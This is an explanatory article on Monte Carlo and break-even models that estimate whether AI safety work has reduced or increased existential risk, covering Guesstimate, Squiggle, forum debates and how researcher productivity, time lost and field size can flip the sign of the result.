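# Sensitivity and sign instability in Monte Carlo models of AI safety impact

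## What these models estimate and how they work

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Its programmes have trained researchers, but its ideas may also have sped up the development of advanced AI by attracting money and talent to it. The models estimate whether safety work has lowered existential risk on balance. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and one point of it is one percentage point of that probability.

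Contributors to the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), LessWrong and the Alignment Forum build small simulation models to estimate the net effect of added safety work on AI risk. Such a model takes the risk that the work removes and subtracts the risk that it adds by hastening advanced AI. Nobody can measure either quantity, so the inputs are individual judgements. The result is often a small difference between two very uncertain numbers.

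### The charge and the replies

In a comment on Dylan Matthews's EA Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Ben Stewart outlined the charge that early safety thinking made the race between the leading AI labs start earlier, go faster and become more intense. On this view, it got future lab leaders preoccupied with AI, helped introduce DeepMind's co-founders, and encouraged the founding of OpenAI. Stewart had not looked into the history and said only that it was plausible that safety work had done net harm. Stewart also noted that the charge has little bearing on future safety work if the race is now running anyway.

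Some critics object only to particular kinds of safety work. In the LessWrong discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt to solve the technical problem had not made the world's situation much worse, but noted that writers they admire had blamed the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for funding OpenAI. A modeller therefore has to decide early what "safety work" covers, because including grants to labs alongside technical research can reverse the sign of the result.

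One sceptic who replied to Matthews's post doubted that the safety movement had changed much, since companies selling AI have their own reasons to make it reliable and to understand how it works internally. Applied evenly, this reasoning reduces the movement's harm as well as its benefit, because companies also had their own reasons to build the technology. Another participant listed gains: better-staffed government safety institutes, outside evaluators such as METR, training programmes such as MATS, and policy advocacy. The participant conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but having it earlier is still worth something.

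Defenders also argue that anyone who counts the founding of the labs as a harm of safety work should count the wider movement that worries about catastrophic risk as a benefit, since both grew from the same early concern. They say that without this movement, the world would have reached advanced AI only a little later and with much less awareness of its risks.

All of these arguments rest on a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose a training programme brings someone into safety research who would otherwise have joined two years later. The programme has added two researcher-years (years of work by one safety researcher of average quality), however long the career lasts. Harm is measured in the same way, with time lost defined as the number of years by which safety work brought advanced AI forward. If a lab would have appeared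 six months later without the safety movement's help, the movement is responsible for the lab appearing six months earlier and for any effect this had on the date of advanced AI, which may be less than six months.

### Ranges, medians and means

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the work, so a modeller gives each input a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. Modellers usually summarise the distribution as a 90% interval, two numbers with 90% of the probability between them, 5% below the lower number and 5% above the higher one.

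In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, a modeller's 90% interval for time lost is 0.1 to 1 year. The modeller also estimates risk per lost year, which is the points of existential risk added when advanced AI arrives one year earlier, and gives it a 90% interval of 0.1 to 10 points.

An interval doesn't specify how probability is spread between and beyond its ends. For quantities that must be positive and might be off by a factor of ten, modellers commonly use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The lognormal's median, which the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall below, is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* uses this relation to fit the distribution. Here it gives medians of 0.32 years and 1 point.

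The mean is higher, because rare large values pull up the average without moving the middle. For a lognormal the formulas are:

- σ = ln(upper ÷ lower) ÷ 3.29
- mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ measures the spread on the logarithmic scale, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations of the bell curve. The means are 0.40 years and 2.66 points. The mean, also called the expected value, is the sum of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Effective altruists commonly rank their options by expected value.

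Multiplying the two inputs gives the added risk. If the inputs are independent, the added risk has a median of 0.32 points, a mean of 1.08 points and a 90% interval of about 0.024 to 4.1 points.

An ordinary spreadsheet would hide most of this. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) describes two common shortcuts, treating each unknown as an exact mean or multiplying all the worst cases and all the best cases, and rejects both as incorrect. Here, multiplying the extremes gives a range of 0.01 to 10 points, which is far too wide for a 90% interval because two independent inputs are seldom both at the same extreme. Multiplying the means does give the correct mean when the inputs are independent, but it leaves out the spread. Someone asked for a single best guess may also well give the median instead of the mean, and the product of the medians here is less than a third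 of the mean.

That gap can change the conclusion. If safety work removed exactly 0.6 points of risk, the median net effect would be +0.28 points and the mean −0.48 points, with about 66% of the probability on the positive side. Under this model, safety work would probably have helped, even though its expected effect is negative.

These results come from formulas only because a product of independent lognormals is itself lognormal. Subtract one uncertain quantity from another, as a full model of the net effect does, and the convenience is gone. Modellers turn instead to Monte Carlo simulation, which computes a result many times with inputs drawn at random from the stated ranges. Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations* explains the procedure for a product: draw many values of each input, multiply them pair by pair, and treat the collected products as the distribution of the answer. For the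 net effect, each round goes like this:

1. Draw one value for every input.
2. Work out the risk removed, the risk added and the difference.
3. Store the difference and start again.

After a few thousand rounds, the average of the stored values approximates the expected value, the middle value approximates the median, and the share of values above zero approximates the probability that safety work helped. The method is brute force, but Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that it works for far more equations and distributions than exact solutions do.

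### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Ozzie Gooen released Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, in December 2015. Boing Boing (2015) introduced it as a free, open-source project that runs entirely in the browser. The EA Forum tutorial *Guesstimate* takes a new user through the steps. A double-click on an empty part of the grid creates a cell, which has a name and a value. The value can be a single number, a range, a list of data or a formula that begins with an equals sign. The calculation above needs three cells:

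```
Time lost (years):              0.1 to 1
Risk per lost year (points):    0.1 to 10
Risk added (points):            =TLO*RLY
```

TLO and RLY stand for the short labels that Guesstimate shows on the other two cells while the user edits a formula. The user can give each range a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution, the last of which makes every value in the range equally likely. Guesstimate then draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression and displays the resulting spread. Arrows between cells show which input feeds which result. The arrows help readers of a small model, but the tutorial warns that large models become cluttered and hard to follow.

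Squiggle does the same job in text. It is a small programming language for calculating with distributions, and the model looks like this:

```
timeLost = 0.1 to 1
riskPerLostYear = 0.1 to 10
riskAdded = timeLost * riskPerLostYear
```

According to Squiggle's function reference, writing "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal distribution with those numbers as the ends of its 90% interval. QURI's *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* gives the default as 1,000 samples and advises raising it for final results; QURI used a million for the graphs in that post. The announcement also says that Squiggle cannot do Bayesian inference, which would use data to improve the estimates of the inputs. It only calculates what the author's assumptions imply. *Squigglepy* reproduces many of Squiggle's features in Python, and *Announcing Squiggle Hub* introduced a site for writing and sharing Squiggle models.

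The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Gooen started in 2019, maintains both tools. In June 2026 QURI stopped development and moved into maintenance mode with no full-time employees, as Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub remain online, and QURI had enough committed funding for at least four years of basic upkeep.

The last large addition came in early 2025, when QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* presented a tool that takes a question in plain words and has a language model, at launch Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the Squiggle code. QURI had found that even skilled subject experts struggled with the programming and often made mistakes in their models. The tool drafts a model, fixes errors until the code runs and, if the user wants, revises suspicious estimates and fills in the documentation. A typical run took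 between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. With the tool, Gooen spent 10 to 30 minutes on each model instead of two or three hours.

QURI told users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions. The outputs were often highly overconfident, left out important considerations and differed widely between runs. The same caution applies to one published example, which put the chance of an "AGI Manhattan Project" within a decade at 24%. QURI advised generating two to four versions of a model for each question and then editing heavily.

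### Use on AI safety

People applied these tools to AI safety almost at once. One of the earliest public Guesstimate models, number 192 on the site, estimated how much one additional safety researcher would reduce the risk of extinction.

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the most ambitious attempt. At its launch, the fund announced plans for at least $100 million of grants and investments in its first year, and by Squiggle's early release in 2022 it had begun trying out the language to value its grants. According to Gooen's comment of 21 November 2024 under Tremlett's *How would your project use extra funding?* (2024), the fund built a Global Unified Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, a very comprehensive set of estimates of its funding. Leopold Aschenbrenner did a lot of the work, and Gooen considered the analysis the tools' largest success.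 The project ended when FTX collapsed. Gooen dates the analysis to 2023, which looks like a mistake, because Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* says the fund ran only from February to November 2022.

Gooen wrote that no later user had been as ambitious and that most modelling inside effective altruist organisations had stayed private. Public exceptions include the Center for AI Safety's field-building models, among them *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, and a tool from the research group Rethink Priorities that compares existential-risk work with other causes. Much of the public evidence on the narrower question of whether safety work did more good than harm is in forum comments and small personal models.

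### How the sign can change

A net effect shows sign instability when it switches between positive and negative under changes that reasonable people dispute, or between runs of the same model. In the earlier example, 0.6 points of risk are removed and the mean net effect is −0.48 points.

Changing one input can flip the sign of the mean net effect. Suppose a second modeller accepts everything except the range for risk per lost year and enters 0.01 to 1 point, ten times lower at both ends. The mean risk added falls to 0.11 points and the mean net effect becomes +0.49. Both modellers' arithmetic is correct, so only evidence or argument about that input can resolve their disagreement.

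Random draws can flip the sign when the true result is close to zero. If the risk removed is raised to 1.1 points, the exact mean net effect is +0.02 points. A simulation with 1,000 draws typically misestimates the mean risk added by about 0.11 points, several times that effect, so some runs come out positive and others negative with identical inputs. More computing time fixes this sampling error, since with a million draws the estimate is typically off by less than 0.004 points.

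A change in the model's structure is harder to spot. Suppose again that safety work removes 0.6 points of risk. A critic might object that the model counts speeding up the labs as a harm of safety work but omits the public and official attention to AI risk that the same movement created. If that attention removed another 0.7 points, the mean net effect would rise from −0.48 to +0.22. Another critic might add a harm that lowers it again. Running more draws or changing the ranges of existing inputs cannot reveal such an omission, because neither adds the missing term to the model.

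In practice, results can differ for several reasons at once. Two Squiggle AI runs from the same prompt can look like two random samples of one model, but the language model may have generated different ranges and equations for each. More draws would make each answer more precise without reducing the disagreement between them.

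## Writing the net effect as an equation and finding the break-even point

The comparison between risk removed and risk added comes down to one subtraction:

```
net effect = N × q − m × r
```

N is the number of researcher-years that safety work adds, and q is the points of existential risk that each one removes. The time lost is m, in years, and the risk per lost year is r, in points. The benefit is N × q and the harm is m × r, both in points.

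### A running example

Take an invented training programme with these values:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | researcher-years added | 1,000 |
| q | points removed per researcher-year | 0.001 |
| m | years lost | 0.25 |
| r | points added per lost year | 1 |

The benefit is 1 point, the harm is 0.25 points and the net effect is +0.75 points. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, though q is not absurd. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, an extra career averts 49 microdooms, or 0.0049 points, which is about what five researcher-years remove here. The example uses single values instead of simulated ranges because finding a break-even point takes only algebra.

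Some published models have no term for harm. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a career calculator by a first-year university student, multiplies the risk that one more researcher removes by the number of people at stake and converts the result into equivalent charity donations. Every factor is positive, so the result is always positive. The student has since withdrawn some of the inputs after a forecaster pointed out errors. One commenter called possible net harm the model's biggest omission, arguing that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development.

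The student suggested a patch, with a 90% chance that safety work cuts AI risk by 10% for each doubling of staff and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. On average, this still cuts risk by 8% per doubling, and safety work becomes harmful on average only if harm is more likely than help. The patch treats help and harm as alternatives, but in the net-effect equation they happen together, because the same programme trains researchers and speeds up AI. Safety work can therefore do net harm even if every researcher it trains is useful.

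### How far an input can move before the sign flips

Now change one input at a time by a factor of ten, in the direction that hurts:

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| q falls to 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| m rises to 2.5 years | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| r rises to 10 points | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Each change flips the sign of the net effect. Cutting N to 100 has the same effect as cutting q because only their product matters. The negative results differ in size because the benefit can't fall below zero. With m and r fixed, the net effect can't be worse than −0.25 points, even if the researchers contribute nothing. If the harm grows, the net effect can fall below that.

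The sign depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, N × q ÷ (m × r), which is 4 here. Each input multiplies the whole of its side, so making any one of them worse by some factor divides the ratio by that factor. A factor of 4 brings the net effect to exactly zero, and anything larger makes it negative. The break-even points are therefore:

- N = 250 researcher-years
- q = 0.00025 points
- m = 1 year
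- r = 4 points

The rule also covers several changes at once, because the factors multiply. Two inputs that are each off by a factor of 2 in the harmful direction use up the whole margin. If all four are off in that direction, a factor of about 1.4 each is enough, which means N and q are about 29% lower and m and r about 41% higher. A sceptic can therefore conclude that the net effect is negative while disagreeing only modestly about each input.

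Economists in the British government call a break-even point a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) finds one by setting a project's net value to zero and solving for a single input, and notes that trial and error in a spreadsheet also works. Its example project has benefits of £3,540,000, an initial investment of £2,000,000 and other costs of £958,000. The investment could therefore rise to £2,582,000, 29% above plan, before the project stopped being worthwhile.

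Equipment costs in the same project could rise much further before the net value reached zero. A 40% rise lowers the net value only from £582,000 to £432,000, which implies a break-even rise of about 155%. The margins differ because each cost is one term in a sum. In the running example, the margins are all equal only because each side is a pure product, and they would no longer be equal if either side gained another term.

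A larger ratio also allows rougher estimates without getting the sign wrong. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts estimates that are right to within a factor of ten. It guesses that each year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) lowers AI risk by about 1 point, and compares this with roughly 0.003 points a year from dangers that build up steadily, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. The ratio is about 300, so a tenfold error would not change the sign, though it could if the ratio were 4.

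### What a year is worth to the whole field

So far we have taken r as given, without explaining why an earlier arrival should add risk. The obvious reason is that it leaves safety researchers less time to work.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published an essay in November 2022 that Wasil also posted to the EA Forum as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They argued that more alignment researchers should work on delaying advanced AI, for example by testing models for dangerous behaviour or by explaining the risks to people at the labs. One of their main reasons was that a one-year delay gives everyone in the field another year to work. In a footnote, they estimated that each hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they were already revising that estimate.

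A commenter called Emrik turned the argument into a formula on 6 November. Suppose an average researcher does x units of work a year and has n years left before advanced AI arrives. Doing research directly produces x × n units. If the same person instead delays AI by m years, all p people in the field get m more years, which produces x × m × p units. Delay is the better choice when

```
m × p > n
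```

For someone with ten years left in a field of 300 people, the break-even delay is 12 days. By Emrik's standard, each year that person spends on delay would need to push back advanced AI by only about 0.3% of a year.

The quantity x no longer appears in the formula. A second commenter, jskatt, pointed out that the formula holds only if every researcher contributes the same amount, and Emrik replied that it already described a person of average output.

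Linch objected that buying time looked about 100 times less efficient than research, because about 300 people worked on alignment and perhaps 30,000 on making AI more capable. Emrik answered that the 30,000 reduce the chance of success of both activities, so their number cancels out of the comparison. Linch disagreed, because labs would happily adopt a cheap safety method, whereas people whose work depends on AI progress have reason to resist a delay, and that resistance grows with their number.

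Linch's reply seems right, but it concerns how much delay a person can achieve, not how much a given delay is worth. In a comment on the LessWrong version, habryka warned that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them keener to help build it. If so, some attempts to buy time lose time instead, but this too concerns only the size of the delay. In a note added later, Emrik was much less optimistic about buying time but still thought it a high priority to look into.

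The net effect uses the formula in reverse, so work that brings AI forward by m years takes m × p researcher-years away from the field. How hard it is to delay AI has little effect on this loss, because those years are already gone.

### When researcher productivity cancels out

This gives r some internal structure. If p people each remove q points a year, a lost year costs p × q points through lost research. Let u stand for every other benefit of having one more year, such as time for governments to pass laws:

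```
r = p × q + u
```

Putting this into the net effect and collecting the terms in q gives

```
net effect = q × (N − m × p) − m × u
```

Suppose that u is zero, so that extra time is useful only for research. The net effect is then q multiplied by N − m × p, and the sign depends only on whether the programme added more researcher-years than it cost the field. The value of q affects the size of the result and has no influence on its sign. With N and q from the running example, the break-even points for time lost are:

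| People in the field (p) | Other benefits of a year (u) | Risk per lost year (r) | Break-even time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.3 points | 3.3 years |
| 3,000 | 0 | 3 points | 0.33 years |
| 300 | 0.7 | 1 point | 1 year |

The last row restores the original r of 1 point, and with it the original break-even point of 1 year.

If 0.25 years are lost, as in the running example, with 300 people and u at zero, the net effect is +0.925 points. If q is ten times lower, the net effect falls to +0.0925 points but stays positive, because the harm from lost research time is also ten times smaller. When r was held at 1 point, the same change in q made the net effect −0.15 points.

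With u at 0.7, the sign does flip. A tenfold fall in q lowers r only from 1 to 0.73, and the net effect becomes −0.08 points. The break-even value of q is now 0.00019, which is 5.3 times smaller than the starting value instead of 4 times, because part of the harm shrinks along with the benefit.

Whether researcher productivity can flip the sign therefore depends on how the modeller values time. A critic who holds that safety research achieves almost nothing can conclude that the movement did harm by hastening AI only if u is positive. If research achieves nothing and time has no other use, losing time does no harm.

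The effect of productivity can reverse. Suppose the field has 3,000 people and loses half a year because of the programme. It then loses 1,500 researcher-years and gains 1,000. With u at zero, the net effect is −500 × q, so more productive researchers make the result worse.

### What belongs in the remaining term

The value of u can be negative. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that well-behaved superhuman AI could protect humanity from most other threats, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. The steadily accumulating dangers contribute only about −0.003 points a year to u, and new technologies contribute more. The paper uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made dangers, which total about 8 points this century. Spread evenly, that risk would make u about −0.08, and with 300 people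 in the field the break-even time lost would rise from 3.3 to 4.5 years. The even spread is a simplifying assumption, since the paper doesn't specify how this risk changes over the century.

The signs of other contributions are harder to determine. In the slower scenarios of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the time AI research is fully automated, AI tools may have improved public reasoning or AI propaganda may have damaged it, and biological risk may have grown. If full automation takes until 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to be in the lead. A modeller has to decide whether each of these makes a later arrival safer or more dangerous, and the total could be positive or negative.

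The sign of u, combined with the count of researcher-years, determines what q can do:

| | u is positive | u is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **N is larger than m × p** | Net effect is positive only if q is high enough | Net effect is always positive |
| **N is smaller than m × p** | Net effect is always negative | Net effect is positive only if q is low enough |

In the bottom right cell (3,000 people, half a year lost and a u of −0.08), the net effect is positive only when q is below 0.00008 points. When researchers are that unproductive, the lost time does little harm, while the earlier arrival of AI shortens the exposure to other dangers. In this cell, someone who thinks little of safety research should therefore favour the programme more than someone who thinks highly of it.

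Two modellers can also agree on r but disagree about the break-even point, because they attribute different shares of r to research. Reporting only the total hides this disagreement. The paper's figure of 1 point a year matches the running example, but it comes entirely from research time. The author guesses that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe and that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve, which works out to 1 point a year. If 300 people do that work, each researcher-year removes 0.0033 points, and 1,000 researcher-years remove 3.3 points. The break-even time lost is then about 3.3 years, compared with 1 year in the running example, where research accounted for only 0.3 of the same 1 point.

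### Counting the people in the field

Once q has cancelled, the break-even point depends heavily on p, which is easy to get wrong. If advanced AI arrives a year early, the year lost is the last one before arrival, so the relevant p is the size of the field at that time, which may be much larger than today's. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a count of about 1,100 people in 2025, roughly 600 of them technical, with the technical side growing by about 21% a year. With 1,100 people and u at zero, the break-even time lost is 0.91 years. If the whole field grew at 21% a year, it would pass 3,000 people in a little over five years, and the break-even point would drop to four months.

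Without the safety work, AI would have arrived later, and only people who would have worked on safety anyway would have used the extra time for it. If N counts the added researcher-years up to the actual arrival, p should therefore leave out anyone who joined because of the work under study. This hardly matters for one small programme, but it can dominate the result for the safety movement as a whole. Suppose that 300 people are working on safety when AI arrives and that 200 of them would never have entered the field without the movement. Then p is 100, because those 200 would not have used the extra time for safety work, and the break-even time lost is 10 years instead of the 3.3 years given by p = 300.

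The cancellation also requires the added years and the lost years to be equally productive. If they are not, the break-even time lost becomes

```
m = (N ÷ p) × (productivity of added years ÷ productivity of lost years)
```

The general level of productivity still cancels out, but the ratio of recruits' productivity to the field's average remains. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If a field of 300 includes three people each worth 100 ordinary researchers, a thousand years of work by ordinary recruits equals only about 500 researcher-years of average quality, and the break-even time lost falls from 3.3 to 1.7 years.

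Timing changes the ratio as well. Larsen and colleagues suggested that a year of research with powerful AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022. If the lost year is one of these, even the lower figure brings the break-even point down to eight months. In their view, however, a general slowdown gives researchers more time but no extra time with nearly finished systems, whereas a lab that stops just before release gives them both. A modeller therefore needs to know how the time was lost. Early publicity that drew money into AI probably took ordinary years of research from the field, while a rushed release at the end would take the more valuable ones.

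Emrik argued that early research can compound, because a useful idea takes time to spread and each person who learns it then works a little more efficiently. If that makes the added years twice as productive as the lost ones, the break-even time lost doubles to 6.7 years. Some of these corrections raise the break-even point and others lower it, and several are large enough to matter when the time lost is a year or two.

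### What the linear form assumes

The equation treats every researcher-year as equally useful, however many came before. At 0.001 points each, 60,000 researcher-years would remove 60 points of risk, even if the total risk were less than 60 points. Over a short stretch, a straight line approximates most smooth curves fairly well, provided that q describes the next researcher-year and not the average of all those so far. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argues that the chance that 500 people avert disaster seems to be much more than half the chance for 1,000 people, so dividing the field's total effect by its headcount overstates what one more person adds. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of total effort cuts risk by a fixed percentage.

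The student's career calculator uses that form, with a default cut of 5% per doubling. When the field has done 1,000 researcher-years, another 1,000 is a doubling and removes 5% of the remaining risk. When it has done 15,000, roughly the total in the calculator, the same addition removes about 0.5%. The size of the field alone therefore reduces q about tenfold, well over the factor of 4 needed to flip the sign of the net effect in the running example.

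*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* keeps the assumption of linear progress, based on a guess that opposing forces roughly balance. Easy discoveries run out, but the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as the design of advanced AI becomes clearer. The paper adds that uneven progress still has an average rate. That average is useful for estimating the effect of a delay of several decades, but much less so for a few lost months, which may fall in an unusually slow or productive period.

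Even with diminishing returns to research, q still cancels. Suppose that u is zero and that more total research always lowers risk, by whatever amount. The programme changes the total by N − m × p researcher-years, so the risk falls if that number is positive and rises if it is negative. The shape of the curve relating research to risk affects only the size of the change. This assumes that researcher-years are interchangeable, which is false if some of the work cannot be done in parallel. In the toy model of *A note about differential technological development*, for example, certain problems take 25 years however many people join.

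The equation also lets N and m vary separately, as if adding researchers would not hasten AI any further. That suits cases where the time was lost through publicity or the founding of a lab, but it suits research itself less well. RobertM, another commenter on the buying-time essay, thought that quite a lot of progress in AI capabilities had come from efforts people began for the sake of alignment.

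If each researcher-year brings AI forward by a fixed amount k, then m = k × N and the equation becomes

```
net effect = N × (q − k × r)
```

N no longer affects the sign. In the running example k is 0.00025 years, so each researcher-year brings advanced AI forward by about 2.2 hours, and the break-even point is 8.8 hours. A programme a tenth of the size would have a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. Its net effect would be +0.075 points, whereas the original equation gave −0.15.

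## Choosing a range for what one researcher adds

The running example turns negative if q, the points of existential risk that one researcher-year removes, is less than a quarter of 0.001. Published estimates of researcher productivity differ by far more than a factor of four. Two EA Forum models help explain why, because readers challenged each model's central guess and got an answer.

### The 2017 model of a research institute

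The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a volunteer research group that spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000. It built four quantitative models, including one for donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the theory of alignment. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, the group's director, Sittler, and its secretary, Jacob L, count the models as its main intellectual contribution. They also call the models "extremely speculative" and report that the team built them in the project's last few weeks.

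In the MIRI model, a donation pays for part of a researcher's career, the research gives MIRI some chance of solving its research agenda, a solution lowers the risk from AI, and lower risk means more people in the far future.

The first link, the cost of a researcher, is the least troublesome. A comment under *Quant model for AI safety donations* gives the model's cost for a MIRI researcher's whole career as $1.8 million, with a lognormal distribution between $1 million and $3 million. Dividing the risk removed per researcher by this cost gives the risk removed per dollar. Two other figures in the comment are further apart, but only by a factor of ten. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours implicitly used about $100,000 per worker per year, while effective altruist organisations in a 2018 survey valued three years of a senior hire's work at $3 million on average, or about $1 million a year.

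The model uses a Beta(10, 45) distribution for the chance that MIRI solves its agenda. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability, and its two numbers work roughly like 10 imagined successes and 45 imagined failures. The mean is 10 ÷ 55, or 18%, and the 90% interval runs from about 10% to 27%. The modellers admitted that a related guess of 1% a year was "pretty made up". A steady 1% chance each year would compound to 18% in about 20 years.

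One critic saw no reason to prefer 1% to one in a million. The critic thought the problems on the agenda looked harder than almost any of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. One of these, the Poincaré conjecture, took mathematicians about a century to solve. MIRI was a small team working mostly outside academia, and the critic put its chance of solving problems that hard before anyone else at around one in a million.

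A defender of the model replied that one in a million is many orders of magnitude below the base rate at which researchers solve the questions they set themselves. This is a good argument against one in a million, but it doesn't justify 18%. Researchers tend to pick questions they expect to answer, so the success rate for ordinary research is probably too high for an agenda chosen for its importance. The rate for famous open problems is probably too low, since they are famous because everyone who tried to solve them failed.

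The chain also needs a separate probability that developers adopt a solution, because solving the agenda does not by itself lower the risk. The critic doubted that Google, Microsoft or any government would use MIRI's framework instead of its own. The defender suggested that passing key insights to Google might be enough.

People disagreed even about work that MIRI had already finished. Open Philanthropy's reviewers compared the output they examined to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A donor who had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years called this unfair and thought a comparison with some of Oxford's most talented mathematics doctoral students was plausible.

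I worry more about the edges of the range than its centre. Beta(10, 45) assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to values below 1%, so in practice a simulation will never draw a value low enough for the critic to accept.

 

A modeller who takes both sides seriously has to combine the two figures, and the result depends heavily on the method. If 18% and one in a million seem equally likely to be right, drawing half the samples from each view gives a mean of 9%. However low the lower estimate is, it can only halve the mean. Entering the two figures into Squiggle as the ends of a range instead produces a lognormal with a median of 0.04% and a mean of 37%, twice the higher estimate. Nearly 2% of its draws are probabilities above 100%.

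The project gave its £10,000 to 80,000 Hours. One reader of *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* understood the reason to be a strong prior (a belief held before seeing the estimate) that no organisation could do as much good as the MIRI model implied, which the estimate was too uncertain to shift much. For example, suppose the prior is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction and the estimate by a factor of 1,000, both lognormal. The estimate gets a tenth of the weight on the logarithmic scale, so if its median is 100 times the prior's, the combined median is only 1.6 times the prior's. The reader found such a strong prior implausible, because learning about existential risk for the first time ought to change one's view of how much good is possible. A modeller who uses a prior should state it next to the range.

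### Average and marginal impact

The second model is an EA Forum table on the expected impact of a career in AI safety. Each column stands for a set of opinions about AI and the long-term future. The leftmost column describes a view in which safety work is well staffed and very unlikely to be useful, and humanity will almost certainly go extinct soon anyway. These beliefs are weaker in the columns further right. The author concluded that safety work looks low in value only to someone with a specific combination of confident beliefs, and found those beliefs untenable.

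Much of that robustness comes from the far future's very high expected value, which, as one commenter noted, strongly affects the results in the table. That value matters when comparing a safety career with an ordinary one, but it doesn't affect whether safety work lowers or raises existential risk.

For scenarios where safety work plausibly matters, the author gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned. The author then divided this by the expected number of researchers to estimate one person's impact, which is 0.01 percentage points if there are 1,000 researchers. A commenter objected that this average overstates the marginal impact, the difference one more person makes.

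The author accepted the point and added a correction. It assumes that each further researcher adds less than the one before, along an exponentially falling curve, and sets the steepness by asking what would happen if the field were half its size. If half the field would achieve a share h of the full benefit, the curve implies

```
x = 2 × ln(h ÷ (1 − h))
marginal ÷ average = x ÷ (e^x − 1)
```

| Share of the benefit that half the field would achieve | Marginal impact as a share of the average |
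|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 5% |

Few people could say confidently whether half the field would achieve 75% or 90% of the benefit, yet the choice changes q by a factor of five. At 75%, the correction alone uses up almost all of the fourfold margin in the running example.

Another commenter thought the objection nitpicky and doubted that anyone could write down how talent turns into results. Returns may not diminish steadily, and may even increase for a while. A brilliant researcher might have almost no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation of such people might manage it. In that case one more person could be worth more than the average, and assuming that returns always diminish would give too low a value.

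### Harm that grows with the number of researchers

Another objection was that the table leaves out harm. Safety researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and their employers, and doing so may give decision-makers a false sense of security. Their work may draw people into making AI more capable, or fix small problems that would otherwise have frightened society into taking better precautions. Competition for status may also push researchers to publish dangerous ideas.

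The author had originally written that safety research seemed unlikely to do enough unexpected harm to outweigh its benefits. In reply, the author revised this to allow that it might, but added that the harm would have to be very large, given what is at stake. This defence is weak where the harm is itself a higher risk of extinction, because the value of the future then multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so it doesn't change the sign of the net effect.

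Only some of these harms belong in q. Drawing people into AI development brings advanced AI forward, so it belongs in time lost, and including it in q as well would count it twice. False security doesn't affect timing, so it belongs in q, and it could make q negative for some kinds of work. A lognormal distribution can't represent this because it is always positive. Rethink Priorities' comparison tool instead uses separate probabilities for no effect, a good effect and a bad effect. For a small alignment project, its default is a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. This gives a 2.5% chance that the project lowers the risk and a 1.1% chance that it raises it.

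A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* had little faith in adjusting a model's inputs and thought it more important to have a theory of why safety work has done harm in the past and how to avoid doing more. The commenter advised against starting a safety career without one.

### Returns per doubling

The commenter who raised the marginal-impact objection suggested a relative cut in risk of 5 to 10% for each doubling of the field's total effort. Thinking in doublings can make sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who advised the Oxford project, built simple models for estimating the chance that extra work succeeds on such problems, including nuclear fusion and machine superintelligence. Suppose a problem is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 2,000 and 4,000, or between 4,000 and 8,000. Each doubling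 then has the same chance of solving it, although each takes twice as much work as the last.

To convert this into points per researcher-year, let R be the remaining risk in points, d the relative cut per doubling and E the total researcher-years that the field will have done when advanced AI arrives. For one more researcher-year,

```
q ≈ R × (−ln(1 − d) ÷ ln 2) ÷ E
```

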